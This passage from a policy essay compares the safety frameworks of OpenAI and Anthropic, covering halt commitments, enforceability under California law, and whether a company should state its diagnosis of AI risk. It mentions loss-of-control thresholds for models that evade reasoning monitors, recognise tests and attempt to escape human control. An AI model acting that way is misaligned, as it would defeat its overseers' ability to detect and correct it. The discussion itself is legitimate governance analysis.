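| Loss of control | Thresholds for self-improvement only. Related abilities are under research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
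| Stopping development | Halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Development may continue if the remaining risk is acceptable. No explicit halt |
| Changes | The chief executive or a designate decides, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The legal department oversees the process, and two boards or board committees review material changes |

In some ways, the legal document covers more than the Preparedness Framework. For example, it would clearly include an attack that killed 500 people, which the Preparedness Framework might not.

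The tiers for loss of control are the most surprising difference. A model reaches the second tier if its work is broadly equivalent to a human expert's and it can reliably avoid detection in many kinds of test, including by evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. At the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an attempt to escape human control. Anthropic's whole argument about misalignment depends on nearly the same ability, and OpenAI's main framework has no threshold for it. OpenAI warns that these tiers may change substantially, and it doesn't attach a particular response to each one. It also doesn't explain how its other evidence would be affected if a model could avoid detection in its tests.

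The split between documents also affects which promises a government can enforce. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose. OpenAI's clearest promise to halt development, which applies at the Critical level, is in its separate Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic similarly uses separate documents for legal duties that go beyond its policy or differ from it. In the policy, it uses "catastrophic risk" to refer to dangers such as threats to human existence, and declines to adopt California's definition.

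### Whether the separation matters

The comparison with a fire code is weakest on who writes the rules. Officials write fire codes after studying a long record of fires, and the inspectors who enforce them don't own the buildings. An AI company writes its own safety framework, interprets it and decides whether it has complied, and it has no past catastrophes to learn from. Outsiders therefore have reason to want to know whether the company has considered dangers that its rules don't cover.

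In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the related argument that publishing these policies helps outsiders judge whether a company's rules are adequate to manage the risk, and gives them something to argue about. But outsiders can only judge this if they know which problem the rules are meant to address. For example, six months of testing might be plenty if the concern is misuse by unskilled people, but nearly useless against a model that recognizes tests.

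A separate diagnosis can also contradict the binding document. Someone who read only version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy would expect the company to avoid slowing down alone in a close race, while a reader of Amodei's essays would expect it to slow down somewhat and push for laws that make its competitors do the same. In November the company followed the essays. That was probably the better choice, but an employee or a legislator couldn't have predicted it from the policy the board had approved.

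Companies have reasons to keep a diagnosis out of their safety frameworks, including legal exposure. A lawyer might well object to a sentence such as "our tests can't tell us whether our models are deceiving us" in a document that a regulator can enforce. Amodei also opposes any law that would weaken companies' existing liability for harm, so Anthropic can't count on regulation to protect it from its admissions. But a plaintiff can quote an essay as easily as a policy, and Amodei has already made franker statements than most in his essays.

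Disagreement inside a company is a better reason to leave the diagnosis out of its framework. People who think alignment will be easy and people who think it is impossible can both support filters that stop a model from helping a biology graduate make a weapon, but they might never agree on a preamble that states the diagnosis. Waiting for them to agree would delay useful rules. A company can still publish the disagreement, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it described three scenarios for how hard alignment might be and what it would do in each.

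Companies also need to be able to revise their rules quickly. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found it had finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving their methods. It had also replaced some placeholder tests with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. A theory of AI risk written into the policy might go out of date even faster than a list of tests, and the board would have to approve each correction.

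That burden looks small for a company whose board approved five editions in 2026. When a company changes its mind about the main difficulty, some of its rules probably need to change too, so it is useful to have both in the same document. An explanation of the difficulty can be short. Anthropic explained the problem of competition in a single paragraph of its policy, and Google could use a paragraph to explain why it might restrict a stealthy model that had behaved well in every test.
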